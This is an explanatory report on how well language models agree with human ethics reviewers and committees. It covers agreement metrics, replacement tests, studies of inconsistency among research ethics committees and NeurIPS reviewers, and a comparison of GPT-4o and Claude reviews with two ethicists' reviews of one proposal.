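# Can language models substitute for human ethics reviewers? Evidence on agreement with expert judgements of AI harms

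## What do ethics reviewers do, and how is agreement with them measured?

Ethics reviewers are people with relevant training who examine a planned study, a scientific paper or a technical system for harms that its makers may have overlooked or played down. They then recommend changes or a decision. In the last few years, researchers have also tried using large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to do this work. The models are attractive because human review has problems. *Development of Application-Specific Large Language Models to Facilitate Research Ethics Review* (Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues, 2025) describes ethics committees as short of staff, slow and inconsistent, with no searchable record of their past decisions.

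Researchers usually judge a model's reviews by comparing them with what human experts wrote about the same cases. The value of that comparison depends on which part of the reviewers' work the model did and how the researchers measured agreement.

### Where ethics review takes place

The oldest of the settings is the research ethics committee, known in the United States as an institutional review board (IRB), which must approve research on people before it starts. According to the World Medical Association's *Background information on the Declaration of Helsinki*, the 1975 revision added independent committees to the declaration, a set of principles for medical research. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Criteria for IRB approval of research* (2020) lets a board approve a study only if it meets every listed requirement. The study must minimise risks to participants through sound design,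 select participants fairly and obtain informed consent.

Under these criteria, as published by the Social Security Administration, an IRB should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained from a study, such as effects on public policy. If a study trains a face-recognition system on consenting volunteers, the IRB is responsible for protecting the volunteers, but not the people whom the finished system might later track. So even if a model agreed perfectly with an IRB, we might learn little about how well it understands harms to the public.

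Machine-learning conferences came to ethics review much later. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, required every paper to include a statement of broader impact and let technical reviewers refer papers that raised concerns to ethics experts. A checklist replaced the statements a year later (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, *AI Ethics Statements*, 2021), but the expert review remained. This second round begins mainly when a member of the program committee, which judges papers on technical merit, flags a concern. NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024) limit the ethics reviewer's job to confirming or refuting that concern, looking for others, and judging whether the authors have done enough about the risks. The risk areas include data consent, discrimination, deception, environmental impact and surveillance. ICML, another large conference, has a similar flag on its 2026 review form,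 reproduced in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026). Reviewers who tick the flag can also say what kind of ethics expertise the paper needs.

Most ethics reviews end in advice. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, and that the organisers assigned two ethics reviewers to each flagged submission. Often the ethics reviewers only wanted the authors to discuss the problem in the paper. Sometimes they wanted a different dataset or extra experiments. The chairs made acceptance conditional on ethical changes for eight papers and rejected one.

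Assessing an AI system before deployment is the least standardized kind of ethics review. The developer's staff or outside experts work out whom the system could harm, how severe and how likely the harm is, and what changes would help. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) mentions internal ethics reviews at Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford that influence project approval. The people at risk usually haven't signed a consent form, and much of the harm depends on future uses. There is also no shared dataset of past cases with expert judgements, which is probably one reason so many studies of models as reviewers use research proposals instead.

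### Finding, rating, checking, deciding

A single review usually mixes several tasks, and a study that reports one score for "ethics review" may have tested only one of them.

ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing*, which covers computational-linguistics conferences, limits the issues reviewers list to "substantial" ones, meaning an increased risk of harm outside the current norms of the field. Reviewers must tie each issue to the association's code of ethics and suggest what the authors could do about it. The guidelines' example of an incomplete review is a remark that some work will bias medical diagnoses. The remark describes the problem well but leaves out the principle at stake and a remedy, and a model that produces only plausible one-line concerns falls short in much the same way.

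Rating severity means placing an issue on a scale, and reviewers who identify the same issue can still rate it differently. In 2022, the NeurIPS chairs rated 31 papers about datasets and benchmarks in which reviewers had confirmed ethical problems. According to Luccioni and colleagues, the problems were minor in two papers, serious in 25, and severe enough in four to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance.

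Checking rules means comparing a document with an explicit requirement, such as that a consent form should name a contact person. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* separate this from ethical judgement, so a missing ethics section or a badly completed checklist does not justify a full ethics review. A model's success at such checks is poor evidence that it can spot a harm that no rule mentions.

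Deciding means approving a study, asking for changes or refusing it, and it takes authority as well as judgement. An American board may refuse a study only after full review, never through the expedited procedure. The American Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki Revision Process 2024* (2024) summarises the revised Declaration as calling for committees with "independence and authority to resist undue influence". At NeurIPS, the program committee decides whether to accept or reject a paper, and the ethics reviewers do not (NeurIPS, 2026). A model in an experiment has no such authority, so its "decision" is a prediction of what a committee would say. Comparing decisions also leaves out the reasons for them. If a human answers "revise" because of the consent form and a model answers "revise" because of data storage, a table of decisions will count this as agreement.

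### Replacing a reviewer, adding one, or screening

How good a model has to be depends on whether it replaces a reviewer or joins the existing panel. If it replaces a reviewer, it needs to be about as good as that person, because nobody else does their share of the work. If it joins the panel, it is useful only for what the people missed, so a model that repeated their list word for word would add nothing despite agreeing with them perfectly.

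Screening before human review is less risky when the model only adds flags, since a false alarm takes somebody a few minutes to check. It is riskier when the model also clears cases that no expert will then read, because no reviewer will catch the harms it misses. Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose something close to the less risky form. Models tuned to one board's records and rules would check applications for completeness and consistency and draft a preliminary analysis, while people would keep the hard judgements and the final decision.

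For the mild form, a language model would be useful if it flagged papers better than a keyword search does, even if its judgement fell far short of an expert's. In 2021 the NeurIPS chairs ran a keyword search over the submissions and found papers that technical reviewers should have flagged but had not, including some that used datasets whose creators had withdrawn them for ethical reasons. Bengio and colleagues recommended automated flagging for later years, and the 2022 chairs again relied on keywords.

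### Counting agreement

Suppose a human reviewer and a model each read 100 proposals and flag those with a serious ethical problem. Each flags 10, and they have five in common. They agree on those five and on the 85 that neither flagged, so their percent agreement is 90%.

That sounds excellent, but most of it comes from the fact that both rarely flag anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement to expect by chance:

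$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater flagged cases at random at their usual rate. Both raters flag 10% of cases, so by chance they would both flag a proposal with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and both pass it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. That gives $p_e$ = 0.82 and κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

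Now let each flag 50 proposals and share 45. Agreement is again 90%, but chance would produce only 50%, and kappa rises to 0.80.

Recall is the share of the problems experts identify that the model also finds, and precision is the share of the model's flags that experts accept as real. Both ignore the cases that neither party flagged. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, $2PR/(P+R)$, and the Jaccard index is the number of shared flags divided by the number of distinct flags from either side. The table adds two models to the example, one that never flags anything and one that flags far too much. In the table, the human's flags count as correct.

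| What the human and the model flag, out of 100 | Agreement | Kappa | Krippendorff's alpha | Recall | Precision | F1 | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 each, 5 shared | 90% | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 50 each, 45 shared | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Human 10, model none | 90% | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.00 | undefined | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Human 10, model 40, including all 10 | 70% | 0.29 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

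The silent model misses every harm but still scores 90% agreement. Serious problems are rare in most sets of real cases, so percent agreement alone cannot rule out a model like this. The model that flags 40 proposals has the lowest percent agreement in the table and a lower kappa than the model that misses half the harms. It is still the better choice for screening, because it catches every harm and adds 30 unnecessary readings. Kappa does not reflect this advantage because it treats a miss and a false alarm alike.

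Recall is harder to measure than precision because it requires knowing the full set of problems. In the 2022 datasets track at NeurIPS, technical reviewers flagged 81 papers and the ethics review confirmed issues in 31 of them, so the precision of the human flags was 0.38. Nobody could calculate their recall because nobody had checked all the unflagged papers.

Krippendorff's alpha serves much the same purpose as kappa but is calculated from disagreement. It equals $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. It is also more flexible than kappa, because it can handle more than two raters, missing data, and ordered scales on which "minor" against "severe" counts as a larger disagreement than "minor" against "serious".

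For numerical severity ratings, many researchers use the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of all variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between cases. It has two common versions that can give quite different numbers. Suppose an expert rates four harms 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a model rates them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The "consistency" version ignores a constant shift between raters and gives 1.0, while the "absolute agreement" version counts the shift as disagreement and gives 0.77. The shift doesn't matter if the task is to pick the worst harm, but if a rating of 4 or more triggers a full committee review, the model will refer cases that the expert would not have.

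Percent agreement and kappa are not meaningful when reviewers freely list the problems they see in a single proposal, because there is no count of the issues that both sides correctly left out. Their lists can only be compared by overlap. Suppose an expert panel (two or more experts who judge the same cases) lists six issues, the model lists 12, and four match. Recall, the share of the panel's issues that the model also lists, is 4/6, or 0.67. The share of the model's issues that match the panel's is 4/12, or 0.33. The Jaccard index, which divides the matches by the number of distinct issues across both lists, is 4/14, or 0.29.

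These figures depend on two judgement calls. Someone has to decide whether "privacy" and "voice recordings could identify patients" are the same issue, and lenient matching can raise every score. Someone also has to decide whether the model's eight unmatched issues are nonsense or real problems that the panel overlooked. This requires experts to judge those issues, much as a NeurIPS ethics reviewer judges a flag that somebody else raised. A study that skips this step measures only overlap with the panel's list, which gives a lower bound on the model's precision.

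Some studies also report run-to-run consistency, which is how often a model repeats a judgement when asked again. A model can score perfectly on this measure and still overlook the same harm every time.

### The alternative annotator test

None of these measures has a fixed threshold for acceptable agreement, so a model's score should be compared with the human baseline, which is how well the experts agree with each other. If human ethics reviewers reach a kappa of only 0.40 among themselves, a model that reaches 0.44 with them is doing as well as they are, even though 0.44 looks mediocre on its own.

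*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this comparison into a statistical procedure called the alt-test. It needs at least three human raters and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items. The researcher sets one rater aside and, for each item, scores how well that rater's judgement matches those of the remaining raters. If the judgements are categories, the score is the share of the remaining raters who gave the same answer. If they are numbers, the score is based on the distance from the remaining raters' ratings. The researcher scores the model against the same remaining raters, then calculates the share of items on which the model did at least as well as the set-aside rater and the share on which that rater did at least as well as the model, with ties counting towards both.

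The model "wins" against that rater if its share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus an allowance, ε, which is included because models are cheap. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for trusted experts, 0.15 for skilled raters such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd-workers. The researcher repeats the comparison with each rater set aside in turn, corrects for running several tests, and accepts the model as a replacement if it wins against at least half of the raters.

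This test addresses substitution more directly than any kappa does, but its allowance of 0.2 for experts is generous when problems are rare. If three ethicists all flag the same 10 proposals out of 100, the silent model ties with whichever ethicist is left out on 90 proposals and loses on 10. The model therefore wins or ties on a share of 0.90, compared with 1.00 for the ethicist. The gap of 0.10 is well within the allowance, the t-statistic is about −3.3, and the model counts as beating all three ethicists without finding any harms. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge the problem with skewed labels and offer an adjusted version of the test. They also advise stricter thresholds where the stakes are high. When flags are rare, a study of ethics review that uses the unadjusted test is not convincing.

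Their own trials covered ten datasets and six models that have since been superseded, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On nine of the ten datasets, at least one model passed with at least one way of prompting it. None of the datasets consists of ethics reviews. The nearest is perhaps a set of expert judgements on the emotional support that chatbots give to queer teenagers. With instructions only (zero-shot), GPT-4o won against three of the four experts. When the same task was split into its ten aspects, every model passed on sensitivity, but every model failed on four others. Because an overall pass can hide failures on several aspects, there is good reason to test finding, rating and checking separately.

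The alt-test also assumes that the same people judge all the items. Ethics review rarely works like that, and at NeurIPS each ethics reviewer takes at most five papers. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this assumption. It repeatedly draws a sample of items, picks three human judgements for each, replaces one of the three with the model's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after the swap. The model passes if, with statistical confidence, the loss of agreement is at most 10% of the disagreement already present among the humans. The silent model fails because the three ethicists agree perfectly, so no loss is allowed, and the swap would lower alpha from 1.00 to about 0.47. The test still needs three human judgements per item, whereas the 2021 NeurIPS process assigned two.

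Omar and colleagues tested 18 newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra. The models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset when they reasoned step by step, and in 95 when each used its best prompting method. Results depended heavily on the task. Replacing a human rater with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha from 0.38 to 0.45 on Scruples, a collection of moral judgements about everyday conflicts, but lowered it from 0.20 to 0.14 on DICES-350, which holds safety ratings of chatbot conversations. The raters in both datasets are lay people, so neither result applies directly to ethicists. Omar and colleagues also recommend running the test only where human agreement is at least 0.20, the level in DICES-350, because below about 0.1 a model that answers at random begins to pass.

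Both tests favour models that agree with the majority. This is a problem in ethics review, where one reviewer out of three may be the only person to see a harm. Calderon and colleagues give the example of hate speech, which often only a single rater from an underrepresented group recognises, and they propose a variant that gives minority votes more weight. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that shared a small group's view rarely passed when a larger group dominated the pool. No measure of agreement, even when combined with a test, can detect a harm that both the panel and the model missed.

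## How far do human ethics reviewers agree with one another?

Ethics committees that read the same proposal tend to find different faults in it, and they often reach different decisions. In 1982 Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz submitted the same three research plans to the boards of 32 major American universities with medical colleges, and 22 boards took part. Every plan had serious ethical problems, a flawed design and an incomplete consent form. According to the National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*, a substantial number of boards approved the flawed designs. The boards objected to the consent forms fairly consistently, but they differed in which defects they found.

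That last result matters when comparing a model with a board. Agreement will look high if it means only that both objected to the consent form, but it may be low, even between two boards, if it means that both noticed the same missing sentence.

### One proposal before many committees

More detailed numbers come from England, where the Health Research Authority oversees 67 committees and sends the same real application to around twenty of them a few times a year. Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, analysed the minutes from two of these exercises. They also analysed minutes from a trial that researchers had submitted to 12 committees without telling the committees about the comparison.

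Trace and Kolstoe sorted the comments into themes and called those raised by at least half of the committees "top themes". A committee's consistency score is the share of its own themes that are top themes. The table gives the average scores and the probability, calculated from the counts, that two randomly chosen committees gave the same opinion. A committee gives a provisional opinion when it wants changes or answers before deciding.

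| Proposal | Committees | Opinions | Probability that two committees agree | Average consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections | 15 | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 49% | 0.23 |
| Sleep boxes for newborns who share a bed with a parent | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 61% | 0.35 |
| Feeding premature babies around blood transfusions | 12 | 9 favourable, 3 unfavourable (after correspondence) | 59% | 0.32 |

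In the herbal medicine exercise, the committees raised 130 themes in total, eight of which were top themes. The average committee raised about 24 themes, including five of the eight. If the top themes are treated as the correct answers, a typical committee had a recall of 0.63 and a precision of 0.23. These figures are slightly inflated because each committee helped to decide what counted as a top theme. A model with the same scores would appear to fail most evaluations, although it would be about as close to the consensus as a real committee.

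Trace and Kolstoe cite earlier studies in which committees gave fairly consistent decisions for inconsistent reasons. The decisions in the table, however, aren't very consistent, and committees that give the same provisional opinion can still reach different final decisions. Ten of the 12 committees that reviewed the transfusion trial initially asked for a written response, but after the replies, eight of the ten approved the trial and two refused it. In the other two exercises, the committees could not question the researchers, and Trace and Kolstoe think that doing so would probably have changed the final decisions.

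### Ethics and paperwork

Much of this variation concerns documents. In the herbal medicine exercise, 37 of the 130 themes were about the participant information sheet and 11 were about the consent form, and only a few committees raised any one of these points. Nine of the 15 committees wanted clearer information about insurance. Eight asked whether the study would collect human tissue, partly because they interpreted "storage" in the UK's Human Tissue Act differently.

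Other differences were plainly ethical. Some committees saw the inclusion of vulnerable young mothers in the sleep-box study as a problem, while others saw it as a necessary part of the research. The transfusion trial used opt-out consent, which made enrolment the default. All three committees that refused the trial considered this kind of consent ethically invalid, and two considered it wrong for any randomised trial.

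American studies of multi-site research mostly describe differences in procedure. Patel, Stevens and Puga (*Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, 2013) followed a quality-improvement study through 14 boards. Twelve used expedited review and two held a full board meeting. Eleven sites required documented consent. This requirement is partly paperwork, but it also reflects a view of what researchers owe participants.

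Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research*, followed one observational study through board review at 43 primary care clinics of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They mainly asked how review by so many boards affected the conduct of the study, rather than whether the boards agreed about its ethics. Trace and Kolstoe also cite a 2007 study by Mansbach, on how boards responded to a standard observational protocol in paediatrics, as earlier evidence of inconsistency.

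So the raw differences between committees probably exaggerate how much they disagree about ethics. They also make models harder to evaluate, because if an answer key comes from committee minutes, a model can earn many of its points by commenting on information sheets.

### Who flags a machine-learning paper?

Technical reviewers at NeurIPS rarely flag the same papers for ethics review. Bengio and colleagues report that 97% of the papers flagged in 2021 were flagged by only one reviewer. In a NeurIPS experiment that year, two independent committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One committee flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, with only three in common. The committees agreed on 96% of the papers because both left nearly everything unflagged, but these counts give a Cohen's kappa of only 0.11.

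The ethics reviewers agreed much more often. Among papers with two ethics reviews, both reviewers found no ethical issue in about 35%, they disagreed in about 26%, and neither said there was no issue in the remaining 39%. If that last group counts as agreement that there was an issue, the reviewers agreed on 74% of papers, with a kappa of roughly 0.49. They disagreed more often about whether the authors had acknowledged the issue adequately, splitting on about 35% of papers. These are perhaps the most useful human baselines for a model that reviews AI research, but they apply only to papers that somebody had already flagged.

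Some of the flags were mistakes. Bengio and colleagues found that some reviewers flagged papers because they disliked them or because the results were badly presented. Others flagged plagiarism, which was outside the scope of the ethics review, although the conference's form wrongly listed it as an ethical issue.

In 2022 the main track had 419 flagged papers, and reviewers had not selected a category of concern for 115 of them. Luccioni and colleagues checked those 115 by hand and found no apparent ethical issue in 103. In the datasets track, the ethics review confirmed 38% of the flags, close to the 39% in 2021, although the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

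For 2023, NeurIPS (2023) reported 502 flagged papers, or 3.77% of submissions, but no confirmation rate. The chairs saw the fall from 4.37% in 2022 as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. They may be right, but the form had also changed, so the counts partly reflect its design. Main-track reviewers now had to name at least one area of concern, and flags for discrimination and bias rose from 47 to 122. The 2023 chairs' totals for 2022 also differ slightly from those of Luccioni and colleagues.

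Ethics reviewers usually address a concern that a technical reviewer has raised. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (2022), read 96 public ethics reviews from 2021 and found that 86 addressed at least one flagged issue. Their standard was lenient, because one shared issue was enough and a flag without a stated reason counted as a match. They found policy matters, such as missing documentation of board approval, in 21 reviews and broader ethical issues in 67, so paperwork was less prominent than in the English minutes.

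### How 272 experts rated AI risks

NeurIPS reviewers judge single papers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides recent evidence on how far experts agree about harms from AI systems in general. It is a Delphi study, in which experts give ratings anonymously, see the group's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran three rounds with 272 experts between September and November 2025. Of the 24 risks, each expert rated only the ones they said they knew about. To rate severity, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels from negligible to catastrophic, where catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths.

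On average, the experts gave "dangerous capabilities", such as deception or weapons design, a 21.5% probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 if current practices continue (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). The interval describes uncertainty about the average, and individual experts' estimates varied much more widely. If about 100 experts rated this risk, the interval implies a standard deviation of roughly 24 percentage points, larger than the average. Saeri and colleagues report that typical severity scores clustered around "substantial", while the experts diverged sharply on the probability of catastrophe.

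Experts agreed more often about which groups were extremely vulnerable to a risk than about which were moderately vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate, on a five-point scale, how vulnerable groups of people or organisations were to different risks. They counted a rating as consensus when at least 90% of experts were within one point of the median and more than 60% chose the median itself. Experts reached consensus on 81% of the pairings of a risk and a group that they rated "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% of those they rated "moderately vulnerable". When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, no risk appeared on more than 27% of the lists.

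Panel members still disagreed widely about catastrophe after the third round. Saeri and colleagues write that the method "exposes rather than resolves" such disagreements. A model's severity rating could therefore be close to the panel's average but far from the view of most of its members. The published results do not compare the spread of ratings between rounds, so they don't show whether the second round narrowed it.

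### Error, expertise and values

When reviewers disagree because some of them have made mistakes, it makes sense to treat the majority's answer as correct. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. This applies to disagreements such as those over the Human Tissue Act, where a lawyer could presumably tell the committees what "storage" means. The majority is less reliable when the mistakes have a common cause. Adding NeurIPS reviewers in 2021 would not have helped much with plagiarism, because they would all have used the same misleading form.

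Disagreements caused by differences in expertise are harder to resolve, because the reviewer who is right may be in the minority. Of the 105 ethics reviewers whom NeurIPS recruited in 2021, only 13 had expertise in legal compliance. Suppose one of three reviewers knows that a dataset's creators have withdrawn it, and the other two do not. A majority vote would discard the correct flag, and a model that raised the same issue would score lower on precision. It is better to keep every issue that any expert raises and ask someone with the relevant knowledge to check it. However, Saeri and colleagues warn that people who study a particular risk may be unusually worried about it.

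When reviewers' values differ, a majority shows only what most members of that panel prefer. Liu and colleagues quote one ethics reviewer who argued that an image-generating method's potential for misuse was not unique to the paper and should not block its acceptance. Another reviewer did not accept that a method's need for so much data was excusable because every other approach had the same problem. More evidence about either paper would not settle how responsible authors are for problems shared by their whole field. Saeri and colleagues describe disagreement about who is exposed to AI risks as largely empirical and disagreement about who is responsible for them as largely normative. One of their experts compared AI to a knife and held the user more responsible than the developer, while another held developers mainly responsible, as with social media platforms.

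When reviewers disagree in this way, an evaluation should report how the panel split and what reasons each side gave. Nine of the 12 committees eventually approved the transfusion trial, but the three that rejected opt-out consent were not necessarily wrong. A model that also rejected it would have agreed with those three committees.

The sources of disagreement are mixed, and none of these studies measured how much each contributes. One rough way to separate them is to let people exchange reasons and see which disagreements remain. Nine committees objected to what the transfusion trial's leaflet told parents about the benefits of taking part in research, and eight of them later accepted different wording. Three committees still objected to opt-out consent after the researchers defended it, which suggests a difference in values but could also reflect stubbornness.

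### Does low agreement make it easier to replace reviewers?

Two English committees would have given the herbal medicine trial the same opinion only about half the time, so applicants' results already depend partly on chance. One can reasonably argue that a model would leave applicants no worse off if it agreed with a committee as often as another committee does, and it would be faster. If it also gave consistent answers, it would reduce the unequal treatment of research participants, which Trace and Kolstoe count among the ethical problems with inconsistency.

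But a model that agrees with committees as much as they agree with one another may still do worse work. The points that only one committee raises may be sensible ones that the others missed, while a model's unmatched points may be nonsense, and a measure of overlap counts both the same way. Low human agreement also makes it easier for a poor model to pass a replacement test. Technical reviewers' flags at NeurIPS had a kappa of 0.11, and Omar and colleagues found that a model answering at random begins to pass at close to that level. When agreement is that low, a pass is mostly evidence that the human ratings are a poor standard for judging the model.

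Defenders of committees also argue that some variation is not a fault. After Goldman and Katz published their results, the chair of one participating board rejected the idea that boards needed more regulation to make them consistent. In *The Institutional Review Board as a Mirror of Scientific and Ethical Standards*, Rosnow, Rotheram-Borus and colleagues (1993) asked whether anyone should expect consistent standards in constantly changing fields, such as AIDS research at the time. In *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials*, Marjorie Speers, then head of an accreditation body for research protection programmes, distinguished necessary variation from the unnecessary variation that arises when boards don't know the regulations. In *IRBs inconsistently assess scientific merit*, an interviewee named Huston says the system will never be perfect but insists that each study needs independent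 review "with humans involved".

One argument for human reviewers is that committees reach decisions by discussion. An English committee has up to 18 expert and lay members, who can invite the researchers to answer questions. The National Academies describe a 1984 study of one American hospital board that was unanimous in 97% of its decisions, and a survey from the 1970s in which a quarter of boards required unanimity. A test that compares a model with separate individual ratings omits this discussion, so it compares the model with what members think before they have heard each other.

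Whether discussion improves the decisions is less clear. Members may agree unanimously because they were persuaded or because they deferred to the chair, and minutes rarely show which. The English committees also still disagreed with each other, although every opinion in the table came from a committee that had met and talked.

Using one model everywhere would remove much of this variation. Applicants would benefit from a consistent reading of the Human Tissue Act, provided it was correct. But committees still disagree about opt-out consent, and if they all relied on the same model's output, its developer would in effect have settled the question for them.

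## When a model and human ethicists review the same case, do they raise the same issues?

Models and ethicists both raise the most familiar issues, judging by a small experiment with one research proposal. *Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses* (Hey, Walsh and Mustafaraj, 2025) compared the issues that two ethicists and two language models raised about the proposal. Every model report contained the three issues that both ethicists had raised. Issues that only one ethicist raised appeared in the model reports about a third of the time. The instructions had listed most of the issues on which everyone agreed, which makes the agreement less impressive.

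### Twelve reviews of one proposal

The proposal was about "Sephora kids", children who promote beauty products on YouTube and TikTok and are nicknamed after a chain of cosmetics shops. A research group led by one of the study's authors wanted to know how the language of beauty content made by or for young girls had changed since 2020. The group planned to collect videos under hashtags such as #tweenbeauty, transcribe them, and sort the transcripts into themes with topic-modelling software and ChatGPT. It would collect no personal identifiers except public usernames. The university's IRB approved the project as exempt, a status that American rules give to some low-risk research on people.

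Both ethicists have doctorates in philosophy. One has worked for more than ten years as a research scientist and ethicist in clinical trials, and the other is a philosophy professor with more than five years on institutional ethics committees. Each read the full proposal, about 1,700 words, and aimed to write 500 to 1,000 words without consulting outside sources. They had to list the main ethical issues, explain each one, judge how well the proposal dealt with it and suggest improvements. The models were the free versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet available at the time, both since replaced by newer models. The models received nearly the same instructions as the ethicists, and Hey and colleagues ran each model five times.

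Two authors then sorted the issues in all 12 reports into 15 kinds, working separately at first and settling their differences by discussion. The last column of the table shows whether the instructions listed the issue among their "common categories".

| Issue | Trials ethicist | Professor | GPT-4o (of 5 runs) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (of 5 runs) | Listed in the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
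| Bias in data collection | yes | yes | 5 | 5 | in part, under scientific validity |
| Privacy | yes | yes | 5 | 5 | yes |
| Vulnerable study population | yes | yes | 5 | 5 | yes |
| Justification for not seeking consent | no | yes | 5 | 5 | yes |
| Bias in subject selection | no | yes | 5 | 0 | yes |
| Fit between question and methods | yes | no | 0 | 2 | in part, under scientific validity |
| Harm to the community | no | yes | 3 | 5 | no |
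| Openness about methods | no | yes | 2 | 1 | no |
| Compliance with platform rules | no | yes | 1 | 1 | no |
| Harm to the research team | no | yes | 0 | 1 | no |
| Environmental impact of AI tools | no | yes | 0 | 0 | no |
| Whether the study involves human subjects | yes | no | 0 | 0 | no |
| Data security | no | no | 3 | 4 | no |
| Conflict of interest | no | no | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Plan for sharing the findings | no | no | unclear | unclear | no |

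Hey and colleagues give two conflicting sets of counts for the plan for sharing the findings, so the table gives no counts for it. They also say the ethicists raised 11 issues, but their lists add up to 12.

The ethicists shared three of those 12 issues, a Jaccard index of 0.25. Calculated from average counts per report, GPT-4o's index is about 0.31 with the trials ethicist and 0.54 with the professor, while Claude's is about 0.37 and 0.47. Both models therefore overlapped more with each ethicist than the ethicists did with each other, so either would pass as a third ethicist if the human baseline were the only test.

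List length explains part of this. The trials ethicist raised five issues and the professor ten, so their overlap score could not exceed 0.50 even if the professor's list had included all five of the trials ethicist's issues. The model reports averaged 7.6 issues, so their highest possible score against either ethicist was higher. The baseline is also very weak because it comes from two people and one proposal. A different pair of ethicists might have shared six issues or only one.

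### What the models left out

The study depended on scraping YouTube and TikTok, which can break the platforms' terms of service. The professor raised this issue, but only two of the ten model reports did, which looks like the worst omission in practice. Only one model report mentioned harm to the researchers, who might find some of the material upsetting.

No model report discussed whether the study involved human subjects at all. The trials ethicist thought this was unclear, because the researchers would only collect public data and would not intervene in anyone's life. If the study has no human subjects, the rules on consent do not apply to it. The professor and all ten model reports called for a good reason to go without consent, while the trials ethicist questioned whether the researchers needed it. These are better understood as two competing views of the same problem, although the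 table lists them as separate issues, one that the models caught and one that they missed. The IRB presumably thought that the study did involve human subjects, since exempt status is only for research that does.

The models also never mentioned the environmental impact of the AI tools, which the professor wanted the researchers to count among the study's risks and burdens. This omission seems less serious, because the trials ethicist left it out too and Hey and colleagues note that estimates of the impact vary.

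It is too early to call either of these a blind spot. Hey and colleagues suggest that the missing issues may need a kind of judgement that the models don't show without explicit prompting, but they also say that the models might have raised them in more runs. For example, an issue that a model raises in a quarter of its runs will be absent from all of ten runs about 6% of the time. The study also used only one proposal, so we can't tell whether the models would overlook the same issues in others.

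Running a model several times uncovered more of the ethicists' 12 issues than running it once. The average GPT-4o report contained 6.2 of the issues and the average Claude report contained 6.0. Together, the five GPT-4o reports covered eight, the five Claude reports covered nine, and all ten reports covered ten. However, a researcher using five reports from one model would have to read about 38 entries, most of them repeats.

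The models also raised issues that neither ethicist did. Seven of the ten reports mentioned data security, and one GPT-4o report mentioned conflicts of interest. The proposal already included plans to store the data securely and remove identifying details, so a comment on data security would be useful only if it went further, for example by asking who would hold the usernames and for how long. Between 79% and 82% of the entries in an average model report matched something an ethicist had raised. This is only a lower bound on precision, because Hey and colleagues did not ask the ethicists to judge the additional issues.

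The number of issues per report is also suspiciously consistent, with both models listing between six and nine, averaging 7.6 and most often eight. Hey and colleagues think this reflects the models' usual answer length more than the proposal. They also point out that an excellent review may raise no issues if none are worth raising. If the models list about eight issues whatever they read, their precision will be decent on a proposal with ten real problems but very low on a proposal with one. Testing for this requires some sound proposals among the flawed ones, but this experiment used only one case.

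Hey and colleagues also compared the wording of each model's five reports. Any two reports from the same model shared between 28% and 40% of their distinct words. They scored between 0.74 and 0.83 out of 1 on TF-IDF cosine similarity, which compares how often two texts use the same words and gives more weight to rarer ones. These high scores are only weak evidence of the consistency Hey and colleagues infer from them, because any two texts about children, TikTok and make-up will use many of the same words. The issue counts are more informative. GPT-4o raised bias in subject selection in every run and Claude never did, so each model was consistent on this issue but they disagreed with each other.

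### How much did the instructions give away?

The instructions listed seven common categories: informed consent, the balance of risks and benefits, privacy, vulnerable populations, scientific validity, fair selection of subjects, and conflicts of interest. Reviewers could go beyond the list or ignore it, but it named two of the three issues that everyone raised, privacy and vulnerability. The third, bias in data collection, falls under scientific validity.

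Six of the ethicists' 12 issues fit one of the listed categories fairly closely, and six do not. The ten model reports raised the listed issues 47 times out of a possible 60 (78%) and the unlisted ones 14 times out of 60 (23%). The split depends on how one reads the categories, since harm to the community could arguably come under risks and benefits. Moving it there widens the gap to 79% against 12%.

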